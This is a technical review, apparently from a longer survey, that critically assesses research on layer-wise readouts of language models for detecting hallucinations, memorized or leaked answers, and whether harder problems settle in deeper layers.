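*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) shows how the makeup of a dataset can affect a detector's score. It examines ReDeEP, a detector that partly relies on how much each MLP changes the readout. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and texts written from structured data, ReDeEP reached an AUC of 0.73–0.75 for Llama-2-7B. But the model had hallucinated in 86% of the texts from structured data, compared with 52%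 of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that used no information from inside the model, and flagged every text from structured data, reached 0.71.

The researchers then tuned ReDeEP and four other detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, about what random guessing would give. The detectors had mostly learned features of RAGTruth.

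In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest gains over output-based scores. They apply the logit lens to every attention output, MLP output and residual stream state, record only the entropy of each readout, and train a small neural network on these 84 to 126 numbers. Across three models and four benchmarks, the network's AUC was 0.81–0.94, compared with 0.53–0.75 for perplexity and 0.59–0.74 for average output entropy.

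The comparison gives TriLens an advantage, because the two output scores are single untrained numbers. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested TriLens within each benchmark, so cues specific to a dataset could have helped it. In at least part of the data, the model reads a supplied answer instead of writing its own, so the trajectory can't show when the model settled on an answer. The most informative layer was early or in the middle for some reading tasks and near the end for TriviaQA.

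In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared trajectories with final confidence more directly. They trained classifiers on each layer's entropy, the output token's rank and probability, and related features, for six models answering TriviaQA and MMLU questions. The final layer's entropy and the output token's final probability were among the most important features, which supports the view that trajectories mostly duplicate the information in final confidence. However, in all six models, classifiers without the final layer had a higher AUC than classifiers with only the final layer.

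So the middle layers may add information. But the classifier without the final layer used far more numbers. Some came from the second-to-last layer, which should reveal most of the final confidence. A stricter test would add the middle layers to a classifier that already has the final one. Liu and colleagues also tested only on new questions from the same datasets.

Using many layers to detect hallucinations may not be much better than choosing one good layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares detectors on the same stored states from three base models of about 7 billion parameters. A method that combines layers had the highest average AUC, 0.960, but only slightly exceeded a simple probe on the best single layer. By contrast, *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe using all layers did better than single-layer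 probes on subjects missing from its training data. It gives this result as a percentage gain in AUC over those probes, so the all-layer probe may still be weak if they were.

Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, also tested on unseen subjects. They asked six models whether 6,084 statements were true or false, and tracked the logits of words such as "True", "Yes" and "False" through the layers. They then trained a classifier on five subjects and tested it on statements about the sixth, where its performance was within two percentage points of that of a probe on the full hidden states.

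In the three models that were already about 90% accurate, though, it improved on their own answers by only 0.7 to 1.1 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. That larger gain could come from correcting a bias toward "True". Lee and Yoshinaga found that words of agreement rise earlier than words of disagreement whether or not the statement is true. If the small model answers "True" too often, a better cutoff on its final logits for "True" and "False" might achieve much of the gain without using any middle layers. The researchers did not test this.

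Nguyen and colleagues come closest to meeting both conditions, but only for unanswerable questions. They trained a small network on the contributions of the components they had identified. On new questions from the three training datasets, its average AUC was 0.86, against 0.78 for the final margin $\Delta$. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered.

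On two unseen datasets, the trained network was more accurate than the margin in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 6.9 percentage points on average. But the margin had a fixed cutoff of zero, while the researchers calibrated the network's cutoff on held-out data. Part of the gain may come from a better cutoff, and an AUC for the unseen datasets would show how much. The network's inputs are the sizes of the components' contributions, not the layer at which an answer settles, so even a clear success would not show that settling depth indicates hallucination.

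## Memorized answers and generalized ones

Researchers use the word "memorized" for at least four things: a fixed phrase that a model has seen many times, a fact, a single training example with a wrong label, and a benchmark question that leaked into the training data. Neither early nor late settling is a reliable sign of all four. Memorized wrong labels settle in late layers, both in image classifiers and in small language models. Studies of idioms and leaked questions find signs of the answer in early layers, but they don't rule out simpler explanations, such as how predictable the answer is. Facts show no clear tendency either way.

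### Idioms as memorized text

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, looked for phrases that a model can complete only from memory. Each phrase had to have a single correct ending whatever the context, and that ending had to depend on the whole phrase. "Crying over spilt" meets both criteria, because a model that relied on meaning alone might equally continue with wine, water or juice. "It's raining cats and" fails the second, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs".

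They discarded idioms shorter than four words, idioms whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one, and idioms for which most of four language models could predict the last word from a fragment. This left 814, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They counted an idiom as memorized if the model completed it correctly. The share memorized ranged from 28% for the smaller BERT to 48% for GPT-2 large. They compared each model's memorized idioms with the ones it got wrong and with Wikipedia fragments of similar length.

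They then followed the predicted token with the logit lens and found two phases in memorized idioms. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the token's average rank fell from about 3,000 to near zero by layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. The probability then rose steeply over the remaining layers, to more than 0.6. In the comparison groups the two phases were much less distinct, and the final probability was only about 0.2. Haviv and colleagues conclude that early layers retrieve the memorized word and upper layers raise the model's confidence in it.

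Layer 20 is 56% of the way through the model, so "early" is a generous description. The memorized words also started from a worse position than the other predictions, whose average first-layer rank was about 1,500. Average rank also doesn't measure settling depth. If 99 tokens rank first and one ranks 10,000th, the average is about 101, even though nearly all the tokens have reached the top.

An intervention gives the claim some support. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the researchers removed most of the MLP output in up to three consecutive layers at a time. As they moved the intervention up through the first ten layers, the share of idioms whose predicted word changed fell steeply, and damage to the upper layers rarely changed the word. But they tested only memorized idioms, and ordinary predictions might show the same pattern because damage to an early layer affects every later one.

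Predictability could explain much of the contrast. The first criterion selects phrases with only one possible ending, while most ordinary text can continue in many ways. Haviv and colleagues give this as a reason for the gap in final probability. The steep rise in confidence might therefore occur for any word the model is sure of. A better comparison would use words the model is equally sure of but can't have memorized, such as an invented name that a story has already repeated several times.

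They also trained classifiers that separated memorized from non-memorized predictions with 77–85% accuracy. The trajectory added information, since these classifiers did better than ones that used only the model's output. But the non-memorized idioms are by definition the ones the model completed wrongly, so the classifiers may partly have learned to detect errors.

Word frequency is harder to judge. The researchers dismiss it because a token's rank at the first layer correlated only weakly with its frequency in Wikipedia (between −0.22 and 0.15, depending on the model). But they used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. Because a few words are far more common than all others, it can be small even when the relationship is strong. The test also doesn't measure the layer at which the token first ranks highest, so frequency remains a possible explanation.

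More recent work suggests that the late rise in confidence isn't specific to memorized text. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied six model families with public training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Under the logit lens, the probability of the next token jumped in late layers for both memorized and unmemorized passages. The two groups also differed in content, so comparing their settling depths would partly mean comparing code with prose. In Pythia-12B, 74% of the memorized passages were code, mathematics or similarly structured text, and in most models unmemorized passages tended to contain rarer tokens.

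Studies of where models store memorized text don't resolve the question. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorized passages in Pythia are most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that earlier studies conflict, since some emphasize the lower layers while another reduced verbatim memorization by switching off attention in the highest ones. Changes to either the lower or the highest layers can disrupt a memorized passage, regardless of the layer at which its next word becomes the top-ranked prediction.

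### Facts

Haviv and colleagues repeated their analysis on 17,855 factual statements, from which earlier researchers had removed those easy to guess from names. GPT-2 medium completed only 786 correctly. These 786 showed the same two phases, and the predicted token came close to the top at about layer 16 of 24, or two thirds of the depth. Its average probability then fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. When the researchers checked 100 statements by hand, 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five. A rule that requires a high probability could therefore assign the same fact a very different depth from a rule based only on which token ranks first.

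Facts from memory can also conflict with information in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used the logit lens to compare cases where a model gives the remembered answer with cases where it gives a conflicting answer from the prompt. In every model family, the two kinds of case separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Changing only the wording of the question could change the probability of the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points.

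### Mislabeled and unusual images

For training examples with wrong labels, the evidence points more clearly to late settling. In the image classifiers of Baldock and colleagues, memorized random labels took over only in later layers. The researchers also trained 250 networks, each on a different random 90% of the images, so they could measure when the same image settled in networks that had trained on it and in networks that had not. They describe four extreme cases, illustrated here with images labeled "bird":

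| Type of image | When held out of training | When used in training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Early | Early | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Early, nearly always on the wrong class | Late | Birds against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes |
| Ambiguous without its label | Late, usually on the wrong class | Early | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | Late | Late | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

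Mislabeled images belong to the second type. A network that hasn't trained on such an image assigns it at an early layer to the class it resembles, while one that has trained on it must replace that class with the given label, and does so at a later layer. Because the image is the same in both cases, this comparison is better evidence than one between mislabeled and typical images.

Memorized answers don't always settle late. A network usually gets the ostriches wrong unless it has seen them in training, so in one sense it has to memorize them. Yet once it has trained on them, its answers for them settle early. This may be because ostriches share features with other birds, so the network can connect them to their class as soon as it has the label.

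The readout takes a vote among similar training images, which also biases wrong labels toward settling late. If only one image of its kind has a given label, that label can't win the vote until the layers have moved the image close to others with the same label. The network's own output weights might be able to recover the label from an earlier layer.

### Answers learned late in training

During training, the networks first learned to put the randomly labeled images in their true classes and only later learned the assigned labels. The layers of the finished network follow the same order, with earlier layers predicting the true class and later layers the assigned label. More generally, when an image's predicted class became fixed late in training, the prediction tended to settle in a later layer.

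"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports the same tendency in Pythia 12B. On all 11 tasks, answers that the model fixed later in training tended to settle at deeper layers under the tuned lens, with rank correlations from 0.156 to 0.660. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of the tasks, including two where it was negative.

This is weak evidence about memorization, because the test questions were not known to be training examples. A fixed answer can also be wrong. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the final accuracy was only 21.4%. If the model acquires a general preference for some answers early in training, and that preference is visible in early layers, the preference alone could produce a positive correlation.

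### Sums with wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which they deliberately gave false answers. One example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, although the true sum is 5485. Every digit of a false answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true one, so the model could produce the false answer only by memorizing it.

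The researchers scored the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 of training, the model gave the true digit for nearly all of the mislabeled sums, even though it had never seen their true answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the false digits. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of the false digits and still solved new sums correctly.

Du and colleagues considered two explanations for how the finished model handles a mislabeled sum: it retrieves the stored answer without doing the addition, or it does the addition and then replaces the result. Logit lens results support the second explanation. At layer 2, with layers numbered from 0 to 3, the top-ranked digit was the true one for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the false one for about 10%. At layer 3, the last, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

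The 50% may reflect a rough estimate of the sum at layer 2 rather than a finished addition. The researchers note that the two leading digits alone give the correct first digit of the sum about half the time, since the remaining digits either carry a one or don't. Either way, the state at that layer favors the true answer over the memorized one, which takes over only at the end.

A second task required two steps. An eight-layer model learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Again, some of the training answers were false. On the questions with false training answers, a linear probe at layer 5 found the true answer more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The false answers started to become readable at layer 4, so the true and memorized answers overlapped in this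 task instead of appearing one after the other. Correct answers to new questions became readable at layer 2.

The memorized answers also partly depend on the reasoning they contradict. When the researchers removed the intermediate person, Drew, from the states, the false answers became less likely. If the model had only stored each question with its answer, removing Drew would have made no difference. The effect was smaller than on new questions, and it was largest at layer 2.

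In the addition model, Du and colleagues identified some of the neurons responsible. One responds strongly when the sum lies between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, whose true sum is 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model output the false answer, 6108. When the researchers put the pre-memorization activations back into the higher layers of the finished model, the false answers lost most of their support, while new sums were hardly affected. Memorization had made small exceptions to how the model adds and left its addition otherwise intact.

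These models are tiny and their task is narrow, but the researchers found the same order when they trained the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture from scratch on the sums. The true answer appeared in earlier layers, and the false one replaced it in later layers.

The false answers settle late because they conflict with what the model computes anyway. If the model had memorized a training sum with its correct answer, the addition and the memory would both lead to the same digit. Retrieving the memory wouldn't change the top token, so the answer would settle as early as a calculated one. Late settling is therefore a sign of conflict, which is absent from most of the memorization people worry about, such as a leaked test question with its correct answer.

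### Memory questions and reasoning questions

Another approach is to look for a signal of memorization in the states themselves. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that seem to need reasoning and questions that seem to need memory. At each layer they averaged the states at the last token of the question within each group and took the difference:

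$$r_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{memory}}.$$

In the middle layers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this direction separated the two groups well, across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Pushing the states along it also changed accuracy. In Llama-3-8B, pushing towards reasoning raised the score on reasoning questions from the MMLU-Pro test from 24.2% to 33.5%, and pushing the other way raised the score on memory questions from 41.1% to 48.3%.

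The labels, however, describe the questions rather than how a model answered them. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question requires. The researchers put all of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, in the reasoning group and all of PopQA, which asks for facts, in the memory group. A GSM8K problem therefore counts as reasoning even if a model has memorized its solution. In Llama-3-8B, the projection of the states onto the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings, as one would expect if the direction encoded the kind of question.

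An experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to testing the process. It used GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 templates from GSM8K and fills each with 50 different sets of numbers and details. When the researchers pushed the states away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on these new versions than on the original problems, and a slight push improved accuracy on the originals. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could partly answer it from memory. This is plausible, but the new versions may also be easier to disrupt because the models are less confident in those answers. Comparing original and new problems that a model solves with equal confidence before the push would help separate the two explanations.

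The direction is present before the model has written any of its answer and shows that the states differ between kinds of question, but it doesn't measure the depth at which an answer settles. A study that found different settling depths for GSM8K and PopQA would also have to account for the kind of question, since GSM8K asks for numbers and PopQA mostly for names.

### Benchmark questions seen in training

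The strongest claim that memorized answers settle early comes from a method for detecting leaked test questions. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the method on mathematics problems with four models. They counted a problem as contaminated if it came from Math500 or the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024 and the model could complete the problem's text exactly when given part of it. The clean problems came from three other benchmarks.

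The researchers used the logit lens to read the probability of each digit from 0 to 9 at every layer, at the position where the answer begins. They added the entropy, the highest probability and the changes from layer to layer, then trained a small neural network on these numbers. Contaminated problems showed stronger activity in the early and middle layers, which the researchers interpret as the model settling on an answer earlier.

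The table compares the method with a simpler one that flags problems whose text has unusually low perplexity. Each cell gives the share of contaminated problems detected, followed by the share of clean problems wrongly flagged:

| Model | Original, LogitTrace | Original, perplexity | Rephrased, LogitTrace | Rephrased, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6%, 5.6% | 87.6%, 1.1% | 63.1%, 2.2% | 29.2%, 0.4% |
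| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4%, 5.6% | 96.1%, 3.8% | 56.2%, 2.6% | 38.4%, 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7%, 12.8% | 93.7%, 11.2% | 63.0%, 4.1% | 36.1%, 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5%, 14.8% | 70.0%, 39.7% | 93.1%, 13.1% | 63.7%, 42.3% |

Perplexity does about as well as LogitTrace on the original wording in three of the four models, but LogitTrace detects many more when the problems are rephrased. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on rephrased problems imply a likelihood ratio of about 29, far higher than for any measure of settling depth discussed so far.

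But the contaminated and clean problems come from different benchmarks, and the detector may have learned to tell the benchmarks apart. Its inputs include the probability of each digit, so it could learn, for instance, that answers in one benchmark more often begin with a 1. Such a difference would also remain after rephrasing, because rephrasing a problem doesn't change its answer.

The clean group is doubtful as well. He and colleagues write that all three clean benchmarks appeared after the models, but Minerva Math dates from 2022, before any of the four models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its main examples of a contaminated benchmark.

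The evidence that the signal appears early is weak. With only the first third of the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the detector had an F1 score of 68.7%. This score combines the share of contaminated problems found with the share of flags that are right. The paper's other figures imply that about two thirds of the problems for this model were contaminated, so flagging every problem would give an F1 score of about 80%. The detector's score rose to 81.4% with the first half of the layers and 95.2% with all of them, so the later layers contribute a lot. He and colleagues don't report results for a detector that uses only the last layer, which would show how much of the performance comes from the model's final confidence in its answer.

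A training experiment avoids the mix of benchmarks. The researchers trained the model for 32 passes on problems that the detector almost always classified as clean. They used LoRA, which trains a smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The unchanged detector then flagged 45.1% of the problems, up from 2.2%, with the largest set of added weights. So exposure to a problem can change its trajectory in the expected direction. More than half of the problems still went undetected, even though the model could by then complete 78.5% of the texts exactly.

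The reported figures cover only the problems used for this training. If the detector also flagged more of the problems the model had not trained on, the extra training would have changed trajectories in general. Researchers could check this by splitting new problems into two halves and training one copy of the model on each. Every problem would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other, and the researchers could compare the depth at which its answer settles in each copy at equal final confidence.

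Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of leaked answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They studied the model after reinforcement learning with deliberately wrong rewards, which still raised its scores on MATH-500, and they treated the problems it newly solved as leaked. When they copied MLP activations from the trained model into the original one, accuracy recovered at layers up to 20 but dropped sharply at layer 21. But copying also worked at layers before 18, so this result doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. Their logit lens example, in which a signal first appears at layer 19, compares one successful and one failed attempt at a single problem.

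In Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the benchmark, the answer emerged only in the last few layers. This contrast may not show that leaked answers surface early, because the depth at which ordinary answers become readable also varies between models. In Rana's experiments, factual answers became readable at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a closely related model. A leaked answer that appears at layers 18 to 20 therefore emerges hardly earlier than an ordinary fact.

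## Whether harder problems settle later

If answers that take several dependent steps settle later than answers that take a single step, late settling could be a sign that a model worked its answer out. In one study, responses with more late-settling tokens were more often correct, but in two others, models used about the same layers for hard problems as for easy ones. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. None of them tracked when individual answers settled on problems that differ only in the number of steps. A later study did this and found signs that answers to problems with more steps settled later in some of the larger models, but in few of the smaller ones.

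### The deep-thinking ratio

The deep-thinking ratio in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* is the share of deep-thinking tokens in a response, those that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers under a divergence threshold of 0.5:

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\ell^*_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L \rceil\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\ell^*_t$ is the settling depth of token $t$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Chen and colleagues explain the idea behind it: a model makes up its mind early about easy words and keeps revising difficult ones all the way up.

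They tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning levels each, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each generated 25 responses to every question in three sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses by ratio into five groups and correlated the ratio with each group's average accuracy. The mean of the 32 correlations was 0.687. The same procedure gave 0.605 for self-certainty (how far the output distributions are from uniform), 0.594 for response shortness and 0.527 for average log-probability.

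Averaging within groups makes these correlations much higher than they would be for individual responses. Suppose the five groups have accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and evenly spaced ratios. The correlation across groups is 1, but across individual responses it is only about 0.15, because every group contains both right and wrong answers. Five points can also correlate strongly by chance, so a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. Two of the 32 are negative, both on AIME 2024: −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

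The lead over self-certainty is also fragile, because nearly all of it comes from two of the 32 combinations. In those two (DeepSeek-R1-70B on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-OSS-20B at the low level on HMMT 2025), self-certainty had a strongly negative correlation with accuracy. Without them, the averages are 0.681 for the deep-thinking ratio and 0.680 for self-certainty, which uses only the last layer.

The result also depends on how the researchers measure the distance between distributions. For GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level on AIME 2025, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.869 to −0.698. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the numerical instability of the KL divergence.

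### Accuracy, difficulty and length

A correlation with accuracy doesn't show that answers to harder problems settle later. Models answer easy problems correctly more often, so if the five groups mix responses to different problems, as the paper's description suggests, part of the correlation may arise because responses to easy problems contain a larger share of late-settling tokens. Chen and colleagues did not sort the problems by difficulty.

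Length is another possible explanation. Longer responses were less accurate on average, and they may contain more routine text, which would lower the ratio. In one AIME 2025 example, a correct response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while an incorrect one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The incorrect response therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the correct one. If each of these tokens is a unit of effort, the model put much more effort into the incorrect response. The paper reports no comparison between responses of equal length.

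A selection experiment does hold the problem constant. A model wrote 48 responses to each problem, and the researchers took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 90.0%, compared with 86.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0 to 3.4 percentage points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a two-point gain is less than one problem. The paper also gives two figures for GPT-OSS-120B's vote among all 48, 92.7% in this experiment and 90.0% elsewhere.

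The selection used only the first 50 tokens of each response, which cut the computation by about half. A model has hardly begun to solve a competition problem after 50 tokens, so the ratio's usefulness in this selection is unlikely to come from the model's effort on the hard steps.

### Which tokens settle late

In an example response that Chen and colleagues plot layer by layer, function words and stock phrases settle early, while answer symbols and the tokens after "+" and "=" settle late. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) found nearly the opposite in a follow-up, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*. They used the same threshold and depth fraction on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with problems in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. Deep-thinking tokens, the ones that settle late, made up 46–76% of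 all tokens, and most were spaces, punctuation and function words.

Both the models and the methods differ. Yauw and colleagues required the distribution to stay close to the final one, which can make tokens settle later but not earlier. They also state that they applied the final normalization before the unembedding. The formula and pseudocode in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* omit this step, although the program may include it. If it doesn't, the logits of the middle layers depend on the length of the residual stream vector, which usually grows from layer to layer, and the paper's settling depths are unreliable.

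Yauw and colleagues did not test whether the ratio predicts accuracy, and no one appears to have independently replicated that result. They used a statistical measure of dependence to find tokens whose final states were unusually closely related to the correct answer. Between 63% and 94% of these were deep-thinking tokens, depending on the model and the subject. That is a modest concentration, since about half to three quarters of all tokens are deep-thinking tokens. If spaces and commas make up much of the count, two responses can have different ratios because of their layout.

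### Which layers build on earlier results

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked which layers use the results of earlier ones. Most of their experiments ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time, $s$, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

$$e_{s \to \ell} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert},$$

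where $\Delta_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is what it adds when layer $s$ is missing. A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ does not depend on layer $s$ at all.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half affected the model's output about as much but changed later layers little. When the researchers skipped a late layer only at earlier tokens, it had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for a few layers at the very top. Under the logit lens, the provisional predictions began to approach the final ones near the network's midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token and computes few results that other layers reuse.

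To test whether harder problems shift work to later layers, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on the computation at later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 16.7, and if the effects are 1, 2 and 3, it is 23.3. The score did not rise with the difficulty level of problems in the MATH collection, or with the number of facts chained together in questions from the MQuAKE collection. There were only 20 examples per level, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

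The researchers also replaced a token's state at a given layer with an average, uninformative one, a method they call residual erasure. This shows up to which layer the model depends on that token. A model that works through a sum in order should depend on the later numbers until later layers. In one arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the network and hardly at all after that.

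Small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics problems used more layers for later steps than for earlier ones in the four examples examined, so the architecture doesn't rule this out. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly did not produce this pattern.

### Effective depth in Qwen models

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to 12 Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Hu, Zhou and Zhang compared base and instruction-tuned models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write long chains of reasoning. They tested the models on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), GSM8K and AIME 2024.

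They define effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from building up its result to refining it. The table shows two of their three ways of locating it. The first is the layer where the cosine similarity between a layer's addition and the residual stream turns positive, meaning that the layers stop erasing what is in the stream and start reinforcing it. The second is the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum. Each cell gives the layers for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024, in that order.

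| Model | Layers | Reinforcement begins | Divergence halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 28 | 16, 11, 16 | 23, 23, 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 16, 16, 16 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 48 | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48 | 26, 30, 30 | 40, 39, 41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 64 | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 42, 42, 46 | 58, 55, 57 |

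The models trained for long reasoning did not use more of their depth. At 32 billion parameters, the divergence halved two layers earlier in the long-reasoning model than in the base model on every task.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that depth does not adapt to difficulty, and their figures mostly support this. The divergence halved one to four layers later on AIME than on HellaSwag in all the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, at the same layer in those with 7 billion, and one or two layers earlier in those with 32 billion. Reinforcement began up to four layers later on AIME than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models, and earlier in none. But in nine of the 12 it began no later on AIME than on GSM8K, which is far easier, so the kind of text may matter more than the difficulty. The measures are also somewhat unstable, as the researchers acknowledge. In one small model, the divergence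 halved at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

### What else differs between easy and hard datasets

Differences of a few layers between datasets can come from the mix of tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, slightly disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers and measured how well it still predicted text three tokens ahead. Disturbing the early layers, relative to the late ones, seemed to do more harm on GSM8K solutions than on Wikipedia articles, as if early layers specialized in mathematics. In the three models they analyzed by token type, the whole effect came from whitespace, which made up 8–10% of the predicted tokens in GSM8K and less than 3% in Wikipedia. When whitespace was excluded, the effect reversed. The experiment measured damage rather than settling depth,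 but averaging settling depth over a whole text can lead to the same error.

The format of the test can also make late layers look more or less important. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and concluded that reasoning relies on deeper layers than knowledge does. But the models had to write out solutions on GSM8K, while on the main knowledge and retrieval tests they were scored only on the likelihoods of given answers. When the researchers tried both formats on MMLU, the deeper layers seemed dispensable under likelihood scoring but important when the model had to write. Damage is more likely to show up in a written solution because it contains many tokens. If removing a layer spoils 1% of tokens, only 13% of 200-token solutions will contain no spoiled tokens.

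*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) reports that a method that can skip or repeat layers to suit each input uses the layers more evenly on harder datasets. The result is about which layers are useful in a rearranged model, and the original model may use them differently.

### How both sides can be right

The deep-thinking ratio depends on how long the output distribution keeps changing, while the depth score depends on which layers affect later computation. Suppose a model with 80 layers has computed a digit by layer 40 but gives it a probability of only 10%. The remaining layers only raise that probability to 95%, and the distribution gets close enough to the final one to count as settled at layer 70. Chen and colleagues would count the digit as a deep-thinking token. Csordás and colleagues would find that the last 40 layers hardly build on one another. Both would be correct, but the late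 settling would reflect growing confidence rather than an extra step of reasoning.

The depth score counts only a layer's effects on later tokens, so it excludes layers that a model uses solely to choose the current token. A difficult one-token answer could therefore settle at a later layer without changing the score.

Models also need less depth when they write out their reasoning. A hard problem becomes a longer series of small steps, and each token may need no more layers than a token in an easy problem. Hu and colleagues explain the success of long-reasoning models this way. Chen and colleagues, on the other side of the question, report a result that fits this explanation. At higher reasoning levels, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate but had a lower deep-thinking ratio. They suggest that the model had moved computation from depth to length.

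### Two facts in one question

A better test is a question that a model has to answer at once, without written steps. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. The researchers dropped questions that a model could still answer when they removed "Imagine" or "the performer of", because such questions allow a shortcut.

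They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the state at "Imagine" described Lennon and the state at the last token described Ono. These are the averages for correctly answered questions:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity appears | Answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
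| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

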